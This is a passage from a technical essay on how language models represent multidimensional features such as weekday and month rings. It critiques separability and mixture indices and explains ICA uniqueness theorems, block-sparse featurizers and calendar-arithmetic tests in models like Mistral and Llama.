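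They applied this to an SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The method recovered groups of elements for temperature, colour and political bias, which they had already found using prompts written for the purpose. It also found a group they had not known about, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Engels and colleagues found nothing like these groups in GPT-2 or Mistral, although some of the difference could come from the model or the layer.

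The couplings test part of what irreducibility requires. If two elements belong to independent features, their coupling should be close to zero, so a strongly coupled group is probably not a collection of independent features. But strong couplings don't rule out a mixture. When each element covers its own part of a ring, Bhalla and colleagues expect strong negative couplings, because the elements are rarely active together. Separate elements for poodles and beagles would have negative couplings for the same reason. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the shape of the points, and the paper's main text reports neither index for the groups it found.

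### Bilinear autoencoders

Another approach is to replace the SAE with a model whose units can cover several dimensions from the start. An ordinary SAE element responds to how far an activation vector x extends in one direction. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, used units, which they call latents, that compute a weighted sum of squares:

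z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The v's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are their weights. With two equal weights, z is proportional to the squared distance from the origin in a plane, whatever the angle. On the idealised weekday ring, Tuesday gives 0.62² + 0.78² and Friday gives (−0.90)² + (−0.43)², both about 1. One latent can therefore respond equally to all seven days, and a researcher can tell which day it is from the point's position in the plane.

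Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model. The "atomic" version allowed one squared term per latent. The "composite" version combined terms but forced nearly all possible weights to be zero, and the "quadratic" version had no such restriction. The quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic. That order is weak evidence about the network, and the size of the gaps is more informative, because each version includes the more restricted ones as special cases and so should fit at least as well.

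At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while the quadratic latents used many more. Dooms and colleagues infer that low-dimensional structure "does not emerge unless explicitly required". If so, the number of dimensions in a latent depends on the autoencoder's restrictions as well as the language model's geometry.

They conclude that multidimensional geometries are common in language models, but some of their hand-picked examples look reducible. One latent responds to particular years, and its points lie along several lines, like the features that the mixture condition excludes. Another responds to references to the United States and has a small cluster for each token in "U.S.", which might also be a set of alternatives. A third is harder to reduce, because uses of the word "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol, with smooth transitions. The main text gives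 no separability or mixture scores that could settle these cases, and it leaves experiments that remove latents from the model to future work.

The division into latents also varied between autoencoders. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, individual latents matched by 15 to 50 per cent. The overall subspaces matched by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. The autoencoders therefore captured largely the same part of activation space but split it into features differently. Dooms and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus more on which split is easiest to interpret than on which one is true.

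### Blocks of directions

Several other methods take a subspace as their basic unit. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activation space into several subspaces, and *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the activations of language models as a collection of local regions, each with its own few directions of variation. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers for vision models. These resemble SAEs, but training limits the number of active blocks of directions instead of the number of active directions, so a ring that fits inside one block counts the same toward the limit as a line. Fel and colleagues found that blocks describe activations more compactly than single directions do, and that the recovered concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

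These methods assume that each block or subspace holds one feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this assumption on synthetic data with known features. They created 128 features, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, and made each data point by adding four of them together. The featurizer had 256 blocks with three dimensions each.

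It recovered the features much better than an SAE with the same number of parameters, explaining 77 per cent of their variance on average, compared with 36 per cent for the SAE's single elements. But some features split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks tended to capture nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. A new rule for choosing between overlapping blocks increased the share of well-recovered features from 77 to 90 per cent. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) likewise argues that making a block large enough for a whole concept does not ensure that the block will learn that concept in training.

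The opposite error also occurred, with up to three linear features sharing one block. Such a block looks three-dimensional, but the mixture index could show that its features are separate. Each data point contains only four of the 128 features, so two features in the same block are rarely active together, and most of the block's points lie on one of three lines. If the three features are equally common, a plane through two of the lines contains about two-thirds of the points. Without interference from features outside the block, the mixture index would then be at least about 0.67, the same as for the triangle of dog breeds.

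## Where do the tests give the wrong answer?

Engels and colleagues wanted their definition to pick out representations that need several dimensions to describe one thing. Some simple arrangements of points pass the tests without fitting that idea, and others fit it but fail. Unless another source is named, the counterexamples below are original calculations from the published formulas, and Engels and colleagues do not discuss them.

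### Any finite set of points is a mixture

The line through Monday and Tuesday makes the heptagon a mixture, and a similar line exists for any finite set of points in a plane. It only has to pass through one point and miss the others, and w is then that point's share. The definition sets no minimum for w, so every such set is reducible.

Continuous noise would avoid this, but strictly speaking, a language model's activations contain none. The model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so it can produce only finitely many activation vectors. Under the literal definition, every multidimensional feature of a language model is therefore a mixture.

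The ε-mixture index fixes this by measuring what share of the data lies near one line, so a share of one in a billion no longer matters. But the score also depends on how many values the feature has, falling from 0.67 for the triangle to 0.29 for the heptagon and 0.22 for a continuous circle.

### "Never active together"

The formula for the mixture condition requires feature b to be zero on one part of the distribution, but does not restrict feature a on the rest. This is weaker than the explanation Engels and colleagues give, which is that a and b cannot be active at the same time. On the heptagon, let b be the distance from the line through Monday and Tuesday, and let a be the position along that line from the midpoint between the two days. Then b is zero on Monday and Tuesday, but both a and b are non-zero on Wednesday, Thursday, Saturday and Sunday.

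Taken literally, the explanation counts a plane as a mixture only if every point lies on one of two perpendicular lines. The heptagon would then not be a mixture, since two perpendicular lines can pass through at most three of its corners. But the literal version would also wrongly exclude features in superposition. Suppose a network stores five unrelated features in a plane, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, and only one is active at a time. The points lie on five rays, which two lines cannot cover. The formula correctly counts this case as a mixture, because one ray holds a fifth of the points.

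A better condition would count a distribution as a mixture if all of it divides into a finite number of lower-dimensional pieces, at any angle to one another. The five rays would then be a mixture and a continuous circle would not. But seven isolated weekdays would again count as a mixture of seven single points. No condition on shape alone can distinguish seven alternatives from seven positions in a cycle, because both consist of the same seven points.

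### Four seasons and seven days

Suppose a model places four equally common seasons at the corners of a square: spring at (1, 1), summer at (1, −1), autumn at (−1, −1) and winter at (−1, 1). Each coordinate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, independently of the other, so the seasons are separable. The coordinates also have natural meanings. In the northern hemisphere, the first is positive when days are longer than nights, and the second is positive when days are getting longer.

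But the seasons form a cycle just as the weekdays do, and the weekdays have a separability index of 1.95 bits. The same calculation for other evenly spaced rings shows how much the result depends on the number of values:

| Equally likely values | Example | Separability index (bits) | ε-mixture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Seasons | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 6 | | 0.92 | 0.33 |
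| 7 | Days | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| 8 | Compass points | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 12 | Months | 1.58 | 0.25 |

Rings with an even number of values score lower than rings with one value more or fewer, because points can share coordinates on both axes at once. At the best rotation of the eight compass points, for example, knowing either coordinate narrows the direction down to two. The compass points therefore score about half as high as the seven days of the week, although nothing about the concept of direction makes it half as unified.

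A score of zero may be right for the square if the network uses two yes-or-no features. To find out whether the network represents a cycle instead, a researcher could add phrases such as "late spring" and check whether their activation vectors fall between the corners. If they fill in a circle, the separability index will rise. But this check only works for a concept the researcher has already identified, and it assumes that positions between the seasons mean something.

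### Latitude and longitude

The separability index also depends on how often each value occurs. If summer and winter each make up 40 per cent of the mentions of seasons, and spring and autumn 10 per cent each, the square's index rises from 0 to 0.28 bits, even though the activation vectors are the same.

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair. The two are independent only if places at every latitude have the same distribution of longitudes, and real places don't. South of 45° south, nearly every inhabited place is in southern South America or New Zealand, so knowing a place's latitude narrows down its longitude a lot. In an extreme case, a set of texts might mention only London, Lagos, Lima and Sydney, all equally often. Latitude would then identify the city, and therefore its longitude. Even at the rotation that minimizes their mutual information,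 the coordinates would share 1.5 bits. The test would count latitude and longitude as inseparable because of where people live and which places they write about.

One fix is to reweight the data so that every combination of latitude and longitude counts equally. But the South Atlantic has almost no places to reweight, so the analyst would have to use a rectangle of land, such as the part of the western United States between 35° and 45° north and 100° and 115° west, and the result would apply only there. Reweighting also requires knowing each place's latitude and longitude in advance, so it can't help in a search for unknown features.

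Another fix is to ask whether two concepts can vary freely, instead of whether they do in the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls such concepts causally separable. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't undergo both changes. Park and colleagues note that even causally separable concepts may be correlated in natural text. They assume independence only for words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

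The drawback is that someone has to name the concepts and find words that differ only in those concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that Park and colleagues' method needs pairs of single tokens, and that it is unclear what pair would define a concept such as truthfulness.

### Two independent features at 60 degrees

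The definition allows rotations but not shears, which slant a shape by sliding its layers past one another. This matters when a network stores two independent features in directions that are not perpendicular. Let u and v be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose the network stores them 60 degrees apart:

x = u · (1, 0) + v · (0.50, 0.87)

The points fill a rhombus. If two coordinates are independent, every value of one can occur with every value of the other, so uniformly spread points would have to fill a rectangle with its sides along the axes. No rotation turns this rhombus into a rectangle, so the feature is not separable. The lowest shared information, 0.36 bits, occurs when one axis runs along a side. But the shear

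(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ − 0.58x₂, 1.15x₂)

recovers u and v exactly, and they share no information.

For two uniform features at an angle θ between about 52 and 90 degrees, the separability index is

S = 0.72 cos θ bits

Strictly, then, even two independent features at 89 degrees are inseparable. Superposition makes such cases unavoidable. The error is negligible at 89 degrees, but some pairs of features are separated by much smaller angles. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that many pairs of feature directions have cosine similarities below 0.05, and many others between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, two independent uniform features would have a separability index of 0.22 bits. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most of the GPT-2 clusters that Engels and colleagues tested scored below 0.2, so an unrelated pair could score higher than most of them.

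The search in Mistral 7B made oblique pairs more likely, because it linked SAE elements only if they were within 60 degrees of each other. But the rhombus also requires both features to be active together. If they rarely are, most points lie on one of two lines, and the mixture index will detect the mixture. The tests are most likely to give the wrong answer for features that always occur together, like latitude and longitude.

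### Whitening and its costs

The obvious fix is to minimise the shared information over all invertible linear maps, not only rotations. This resembles independent component analysis, a standard statistical method in which each component is a weighted sum of the original variables (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000, *Independent Component Analysis*). There are theorems on when the independent components are unique.

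The search is usually simpler if we whiten the data first, which means rescaling them so that they have the same variance in every direction. For the rhombus, this takes three steps:

1. Find the directions of greatest and least variance, which are the rhombus's two diagonals.
2. Divide each diagonal coordinate by its standard deviation, 0.71 for the long diagonal and 0.41 for the short one. The rhombus becomes a square.
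3. Rotate the square until its sides line up with the axes. The coordinates are now u and v, apart from their scale and possibly their order and signs.

Engels and colleagues also rescale their data, but they divide every coordinate by the same number, which leaves the angles unchanged.

If independent components exist, whitening followed by rotation finds the same ones as a search over all linear maps. Otherwise, the two methods can disagree. The weekday heptagon already has equal variance in every direction, so whitening leaves it unchanged and its index stays at 1.95 bits. If the axes need not be perpendicular, we can choose them so that pairs of days share coordinates, and the index falls to 1.09 bits.

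Whitening also amplifies weak directions. If a feature is a single number with faint independent noise at right angles to it, whitening stretches the noise until it varies as much as the feature, and the test then counts two independent features instead of one. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same effect in CLIP, a model that represents images. The 95 strongest of CLIP's 768 directions account for about two-thirds of the average squared length of its vectors before whitening, but 12 per cent (95/768) afterwards.

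### Which directions are perpendicular?

Whitening amounts to choosing a different inner product, the rule that determines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The directions of u and v are 60 degrees apart under the ordinary inner product, the dot product, but they are perpendicular under another, and the same points are then separable.

The mixture index does not depend on this choice. It is the maximum share over every vector v and constant c, with the width of the band set relative to the average distance of the same points, so a shear changes the best v but not the maximum share. The separability index does depend on this choice, even for the weekday ring. Stretching the heptagon by 25 per cent along a suitable axis makes two of the lines through pairs of days perpendicular, which reduces the index from 1.95 to 1.09 bits.

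Park and colleagues show that training does not determine which inner product to use in the last layer of a language model. The model calculates next-word probabilities from the dot products of a vector λ for the text so far with a vector γ for each possible word. Suppose we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. The dot products and probabilities stay the same, but the angles between the γ vectors can change. Two models can therefore give identical outputs even if the angle between u and v is 60 degrees in one and 90 degrees in the other.

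Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They estimate it by whitening the word vectors. This still leaves one free number for each dimension. They set these numbers to 1 but acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. In a plane with two independent features, changing these numbers only stretches the two perpendicular axes, so the separability index stays at zero. Stretching a ring, however, can change its index. Park and colleagues also leave intermediate layers, where Engels and colleagues found the rings, to future work.

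The evidence that whitening reveals meaningful structure is mixed:

- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an SAE trained on the word vectors of Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, learned meaningful features only if the vectors were whitened first.
- In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, whitening weakened the match between word vectors and people's ratings of the words' meanings.
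- *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the directions picked out by the causal inner product help to align representation spaces. Across 17 models and four language pairs, there was no measurable improvement.
- Golechha and colleagues found that whitening made almost everything nearly perpendicular, including joy and sadness, random categories of unrelated words, and concepts in an untrained model.

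The last result means that perpendicular directions after whitening are weak evidence that two concepts are independent. The separability index is less affected because it also detects dependence that whitening cannot remove, as the heptagon shows.

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should state the inner product as part of any claim that depends on it. They also show that it matters where researchers measure a vector. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking their dot products. We can shear all the queries and apply the compensating map to the keys without changing any output. A separability index calculated on queries or keys can therefore differ between two models that compute the same function. This change does not affect the main activation vectors that pass from layer to layer, so it does not undermine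 the scores for the weekday ring.

### Infinite information

The two coordinates of a perfect circle share infinite information, so any measured score is finite only because of noise or the size of the grid cells. With unlimited data, a perfect circle would score about 2.5 bits on the 40 by 40 grid that Engels and colleagues used, and a little over 3 on an 80 by 80 grid. Each further halving of the cell width adds nearly one more bit.

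Noise limits the score in a similar way. If the points scatter around the circle with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of its radius, the true shared information is roughly 3.5 bits, and halving the scatter adds almost another bit. A high score can therefore reflect how sharp the ring is rather than whether it is one feature.

The exact shared information can also be infinite when the coordinates are independent for almost all of the data. Suppose 99 per cent of the points form a round Gaussian cloud and the other 1 per cent lie exactly on a circle. The shared information is then infinite at every rotation. An estimate from a coarse grid is low, which is more sensible here than the exact value it approximates.

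Researchers could make scores comparable by adding noise in proportion to each feature's size before scoring it. But the noise would hide any finer structure, and researchers would have to choose how much to add, because the definition doesn't specify which differences in position are large enough to affect the network.

### Dependence that no plane shows

Three coordinates can depend on one another even if every pair is independent. Suppose a model represents phrases such as "not bad" with three coordinates. The first is positive if the adjective is favourable, the second is positive if the phrase doesn't negate the adjective, and the third is positive if the overall judgement is favourable. The third sign is always the product of the first two, so "not bad" has the signs minus, minus, plus.

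Suppose the four allowed combinations of signs are equally common, and the sizes of the three coordinates vary independently and uniformly. Any two coordinates are then independent, and a plot of them is an evenly filled rectangle. But the first two together determine the sign of the third, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

If the three coordinates have different variances, they are also the principal components. Engels and colleagues' procedure would score the plane of the first and second components and the plane of the second and third, find no shared information in either, and rate the feature as perfectly separable. Adding the plane of the first and third would not change the result. But if the sizes are continuous, the feature is irreducible under the exact definition. Its points fill four of the eight corners of a box, no rotation can split them into independent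 groups of coordinates, and no plane contains a positive share of them.

The full fix is to rotate the points in three dimensions and compare each coordinate with the other two together. With 40 bins per axis, there would be 64,000 cells, so a cluster of a few thousand points would leave nearly all of them empty and chance would inflate the score. Trying 1,000 values for each of the three angles would also take a billion rotations.

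A check that takes less computation is to subtract the mean from each coordinate and average the product of all three. The average is zero whenever one coordinate is independent of the other two. In this example, with sizes between 0 and 1, it is 1/8. But it is also zero for any distribution that is symmetric about the origin, including a spherical shell, whose three coordinates are strongly dependent.

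## When is there only one way to split a representation into independent parts?

If a set of activation vectors can be split into independent parts in two different ways that work equally well, there is little reason to call either set of parts the network's features. Statisticians who study mixed signals, such as overlapping voices, have shown that data meeting certain conditions have only one decomposition into independent parts that cannot be split further. Unlike the separability index, this result does not depend on the angles between directions, but language models probably violate its conditions.

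### Unmixing two voices

Hyvärinen and Oja introduce independent component analysis (ICA) with a room in which two people talk at once while two microphones record them. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices s₁ and s₂:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

In matrix form, this is x = As. If we knew the weights in A, we could solve the equations for the voices. ICA has to find both A and s from the recordings alone, by assuming that the voices are independent. The recordings stay the same if we double a voice and halve its weights, flip the sign of both, or renumber the voices along with their weights, so ICA cannot recover the volume or sign of a voice, or the order of the voices. But it does recover the direction each voice contributes to the recordings, just as whitening and rotation recovered the two directions of the rhombus in the previous section.

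When the sources are uniform, as in the rhombus, the sides of the shape already show the directions. A more general method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. One measure of the difference is the kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, this is E[y⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. If both sources are uniform with variance 1, the coordinate along an axis at angle t to the first source has kurtosis

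−1.2 (cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t)

The kurtosis is −1.2 when the axis is at 0 or 90 degrees and measures one source, but only −0.6 at 45 degrees, where the axis measures an equal mixture of both. An ICA algorithm can therefore whiten the data and then rotate them until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible.

### The Gaussian exception

If both sources are Gaussian, the kurtosis is 0 at every angle and the search has nothing to go on. No other measure would help, because the joint density of two independent Gaussians with variance 1 is

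p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

If the sources are independent Gaussians with zero mean and equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation leaves the distribution unchanged and the coordinates independent. The original axes therefore can't be recovered from the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the problem back to factor analysis, an older method that assumes Gaussian sources. If only one source is Gaussian, the axes can still be recovered, because the other sources can be identified by their non-Gaussian distributions.

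Gaussians are the only exception. In the 1950s, Darmois and Skitovich proved that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian. Dice rolls are not Gaussian, so the sum and the difference of two dice must be dependent. For example, a sum of 12 means that both dice show six, so the difference is 0. For two independent Gaussians with equal variance, the sum and the difference are independent. So if a second analyst finds independent coordinates that mix the first analyst's sources, any source that contributes to more than one of them must be Gaussian.

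### From single coordinates to groups

ICA does not fit a ring, because no choice of axes makes a ring's two coordinates independent. *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) extended ICA to sources with several dimensions. Cardoso described a one-dimensional source by the line it occupies, which avoids choosing an arbitrary vector length. A source with more dimensions can then be described by a plane or a larger subspace. His example was a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer developed independent subspace analysis, a method for finding independent groups of coordinates that assumes groups of equal size and a particular form of dependence within each group.

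Fixing the group size in advance doesn't help someone who wants to find out how many dimensions a feature has. But if groups can have any size, treating the whole activation space as one group is always a trivial solution. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, avoided this problem by requiring each group to be irreducible, meaning that it contains no lower-dimensional independent component. His definition differs from that of Engels and colleagues in that it allows any invertible linear map, not just rotations, and does not consider mixtures. "Linearly irreducible" is a clearer name for this sense of irreducible.

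A continuous ring is linearly irreducible because independent coordinates need points that fill a rectangle or a grid, and a linear map can only turn a circle into an ellipse. Among evenly spaced rings with a finite number of values, only the square of four seasons splits into independent parts. Any larger grid has three points in a line, and a line meets a circle at most twice. The eight compass points are therefore linearly irreducible, like the seven days, even though they have a much lower separability index. The triangle of dog breeds, which is a mixture, is also linearly irreducible.

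### The uniqueness theorem

Theis stated the theorem, and Gutch and Theis, in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility*, gave a fuller sketch of the proof. Let X be a random vector with finite covariance and no Gaussian independent component. Then there is an invertible matrix W such that

WX = (S₁, …, Sₖ)

where the parts Sᵢ are linearly irreducible and independent of one another. Any other decomposition of this kind has the same parts, except that their order may differ and an invertible linear map may change the coordinates inside each part.

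For activation vectors, this means the distribution determines the number of subspaces, their dimensions and their positions. It doesn't determine the axes inside each subspace, so an analyst can rotate, stretch or shear the coordinates of a plane. If we also require the coordinates in each subspace to be uncorrelated and have variance 1, only rotations and reflections are still allowed. *Convolution Skew-$t$ Distributions* (2026) uses the theorem to work out which parameters of a family of distributions the data can determine.

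If X contains Gaussian components, an extended version of the theorem groups them into one Gaussian part. The subspace of that part is unique, but it can be divided into components in more than one way. Because Gaussian components are allowed, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) requires only finite covariance.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that a second analyst divides the same data into two independent groups, and let S be one of the first analyst's irreducible parts. If S contributes to both groups, there are two possibilities:

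- **The contributions do not overlap.** The numbers of dimensions that S contributes to the two groups add up to the dimension of S. In that case, S itself splits into two independent pieces, so it was not irreducible.
- **The contributions overlap.** The numbers add up to more than the dimension of S. By an argument like that of Darmois and Skitovich, S then contains a Gaussian component, which the theorem excludes.

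Each irreducible part must therefore belong entirely to one group. If the second analyst also uses irreducible parts, the smallest part in either decomposition must match a part in the other. We can remove this pair and repeat the argument until no parts are left.

### Two rings in four dimensions

Suppose a network represents dates by combining a ring for the time of the week with a ring for the time of the year. Let the angles α and β be independent and uniform, so that the activation vector is

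x = (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β)

Each ring is linearly irreducible and has no Gaussian component, because its coordinates never go beyond 1. The theorem then says that the two planes are the only solution. To see a rival fail, suppose a second analyst proposes these two groups instead:

P = (cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) / √2

Q = (cos α − cos β, sin α − sin β) / √2

All four coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so a method that looked only at correlations could not reject this split. But the squared length of P is 1 + cos(α − β) and that of Q is 1 − cos(α − β). These add up to 2, so Q is short when P is long, and the groups are dependent.

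Kurtosis distinguishes the planes of the two rings but not the axes within each plane. It is −1.5 along any axis inside either plane and −0.75 along an axis halfway between them. Ordinary ICA would therefore pick arbitrary axes in each plane, and an analyst would then have to work out which axes belong together. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz prove in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that this two-step procedure works for several kinds of source, including two-dimensional ones whose distribution stays the same after a 90-degree turn. A smooth ring meets this condition, as do twelve evenly spaced and equally common months. Seven weekdays do not, but the procedure might still work for them because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

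Even when only one split is correct, a search can settle on a wrong one. Gutch and Theis combined points from a wireframe cube and a solid disc, then tried 200,000 random rotations of the five-dimensional data. Their measure of dependence was low at the right split, but also at two wrong splits in which the cube and the disc had exchanged one or two axes. One wrong split even scored slightly lower than the right one (0.0107 compared with 0.0135). The right split was clearly the best only after further searching near each candidate, when it scored 0.0002 and the others scored more than 0.005.

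### What two analysts must agree on

The theorem supports a realist view that features exist in the network whatever method an analyst uses. If the conditions hold and data are unlimited, two analysts who look for linearly irreducible independent parts must find the same subspaces, even if they haven't agreed on an inner product. If one network's activation space is a sheared copy of another's, the shear maps the original's subspaces to the copy's. The theorem picks out the weekday plane but no particular axes within it, so the analysts may still choose different ones.

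However, they must use the same distribution of texts, since correlations in a different set of texts could join two parts into one. They must also agree to define parts by their independence. The theorem guarantees that only one split meets this definition, but it gives no reason to apply the definition to a neural network.

### More features than dimensions

Because W is invertible, the dimensions of the parts must add up to the dimension of the activation space. The theorem therefore allows at most 768 parts in GPT-2-small, which is too few if the model uses superposition.

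The split given by the uniqueness theorem can fail to separate independent features. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, five features lie along five different lines in a plane. Suppose they are active rarely and independently of one another. If two linear coordinates of the plane were independent, each feature could contribute to only one of them, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, and the five features would have to lie along just two lines. The plane is therefore linearly irreducible, so under the uniqueness theorem the five independent features form a single two-dimensional part.

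A version of ICA can recover the feature directions in this case. According to *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (2013), it can do so for independent non-Gaussian sources as long as no two directions are parallel, even if there are more sources than dimensions. The pentagon meets this condition. Recovering the strengths of all five features on a given input requires a further assumption, such as that features are rarely active, because two equations cannot determine five unknowns. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that ICA with extra components and noise is very similar to dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The 2013 paper listed an efficient algorithm for features that occupy whole subspaces as an open problem.

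### Dependent features and finite data

Language models have many features that exclude each other, and such features are dependent. For example, a token cannot be both a weekday and a month. In the synthetic test of Engels and colleagues, a point on one of the two rings has zero coordinates in the other ring's plane, so the planes are dependent. No other linear split gives independent parts, because independence requires every combination of the parts' values to be possible, and two rings in different planes do not contain them all.

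Under the uniqueness theorem, the two rings therefore form one four-dimensional part, whereas the mixture condition separates them. In a real model, hundreds of mutually exclusive features could merge into one unique part that covers much of the activation space but explains very little.

Theis warns that if an analyst settles for parts that are as independent as possible, the result is no longer unique and depends on the algorithm and how it measures independence. He ran three ICA algorithms on data made from a two-dimensional part and a one-dimensional part, neither of which splits further. In 100 runs, none of the algorithms recovered the original axes, although two found the right subspaces.

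Finite samples cause a similar problem, since chance makes even independent parts look slightly dependent. Requiring exact independence would merge everything into one part, so Theis ignored dependence below a threshold. In a noisy simulation with 40 dimensions, a threshold of 0.1 correctly recovered ten blocks of one to six dimensions. But he calls the choice of threshold "non-trivial", and analysts who choose different thresholds can count different numbers of parts. Gutch and Theis expected that enough samples would identify the true parts, but left the proof to later work.

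### Radius and angle

The theorem also depends on allowing only linear maps. Suppose the points of a thick ring have a radius r spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 and, independently, an angle θ spread evenly around the circle. This ring is linearly irreducible, because no linear map turns it into a rectangle. But the curved coordinates r and θ split it into two independent one-dimensional parts. These coordinates might have natural meanings, such as how strongly the text refers to a time and which time of the week it is.

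These curved coordinates are far from unique. Consider a twisted angle:

θ′ = θ + 514° × (r − 1)

At any given radius, the twist turns the whole circle by a fixed amount, which leaves an even spread of angles unchanged. So θ′ is also independent of r, and r and θ′ together identify every point. But θ′ doesn't identify the day by itself, because a Monday at radius 1.1 and a Tuesday at radius 1 both have a θ′ of about 51 degrees. Replacing 514 with any other number gives another independent pair.

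Even the horizontal coordinate can count as an independent part. In 1952, Darmois showed how to construct, for any variable, a second variable that is independent of it. For a point on the thick ring, the second variable is the share of points with the same horizontal coordinate that lie below it. This share is evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever the horizontal coordinate is, so the two are independent, and together they identify the point. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it "absurd" that, on this basis, any observed variable could be an independent component. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) shows that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted.

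*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proves that requiring the coordinates to have particular distributions does not make the split unique either. For any set of independent variables with a density, infinitely many one-to-one functions preserve the distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. To construct such a function using the Gaussian exception, we can convert r and θ to Gaussian variables by matching percentiles, rotate those variables by 45 degrees, and convert them back. The new radius and angle have the same distribution as the old ones and are still independent of each other, but each depends on both of the originals.

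The problem also appears in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods for finding separate factors in images. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

### Restoring uniqueness

Extra information can rule out the unwanted solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* adds an observed variable, such as a class label, and requires the components to be independent for each value of that variable. Suppose news reports mention Mondays more often and restaurant reviews mention Saturdays more often, but r and θ are independent within each type of text. Among the news reports, the Monday peak then falls at a different θ′ for each r, so θ′ depends on r. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that each context adds constraints, as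 does each time lag in a time series. The method works only if the distributions vary enough between contexts, and even then it usually recovers each component only up to a nonlinear change of its scale.

*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) drops statistical independence. One of its criteria uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each factor changes. It compares the number of non-zero entries when the coordinates respect a proposed split with the number when they do not. In the example of the two rings, changing α affects only the first two entries of the activation vector and changing β only the last two, so at a typical point four of the Jacobian's eight entries are non-zero. Replacing either angle with a mixture of the two raises the number to at least six. The criterion does not involve probabilities, so factors can count as separate even if they are correlated or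 some combinations of their values never occur.

But the theorem based on this criterion also requires the map from factors to data to be locally invertible, which excludes superposition. The number of non-zero entries in the Jacobian depends on the axes of the activation space. If we rotate the four-dimensional space arbitrarily, all eight entries are usually non-zero, and α and β no longer give the sparsest description. To identify a language model's features with this criterion, an analyst would therefore first need a reason to prefer one set of axes.

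## Does the network use the subspace as one unit?

If a network's later layers only ever use the two coordinates of a plane together, an analyst has grounds for treating the plane as one feature, regardless of how its points are distributed. The analyst has grounds for splitting the plane along its horizontal and vertical axes if one part of the network reads the horizontal coordinate and another part reads the vertical one. Researchers test how the network uses the plane by intervening on it while the network performs a task that depends on it.

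### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues chose two tasks in which a model might use its rings. A typical weekday prompt is "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the month prompts follow the same pattern. Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 weekday prompts, while twelve starting months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts. An answer counts as correct if the model scores the right day or month above all the others.

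| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does about as well as guessing on calendar arithmetic, although it has both rings. A network can therefore contain a ring without being able to calculate with it. Because GPT-2 scored so low, Engels and colleagues could study calendar arithmetic only in Mistral and Llama. Their causal evidence therefore comes from those two networks, while their statistical evidence, the separability and mixture indices, comes from GPT-2.

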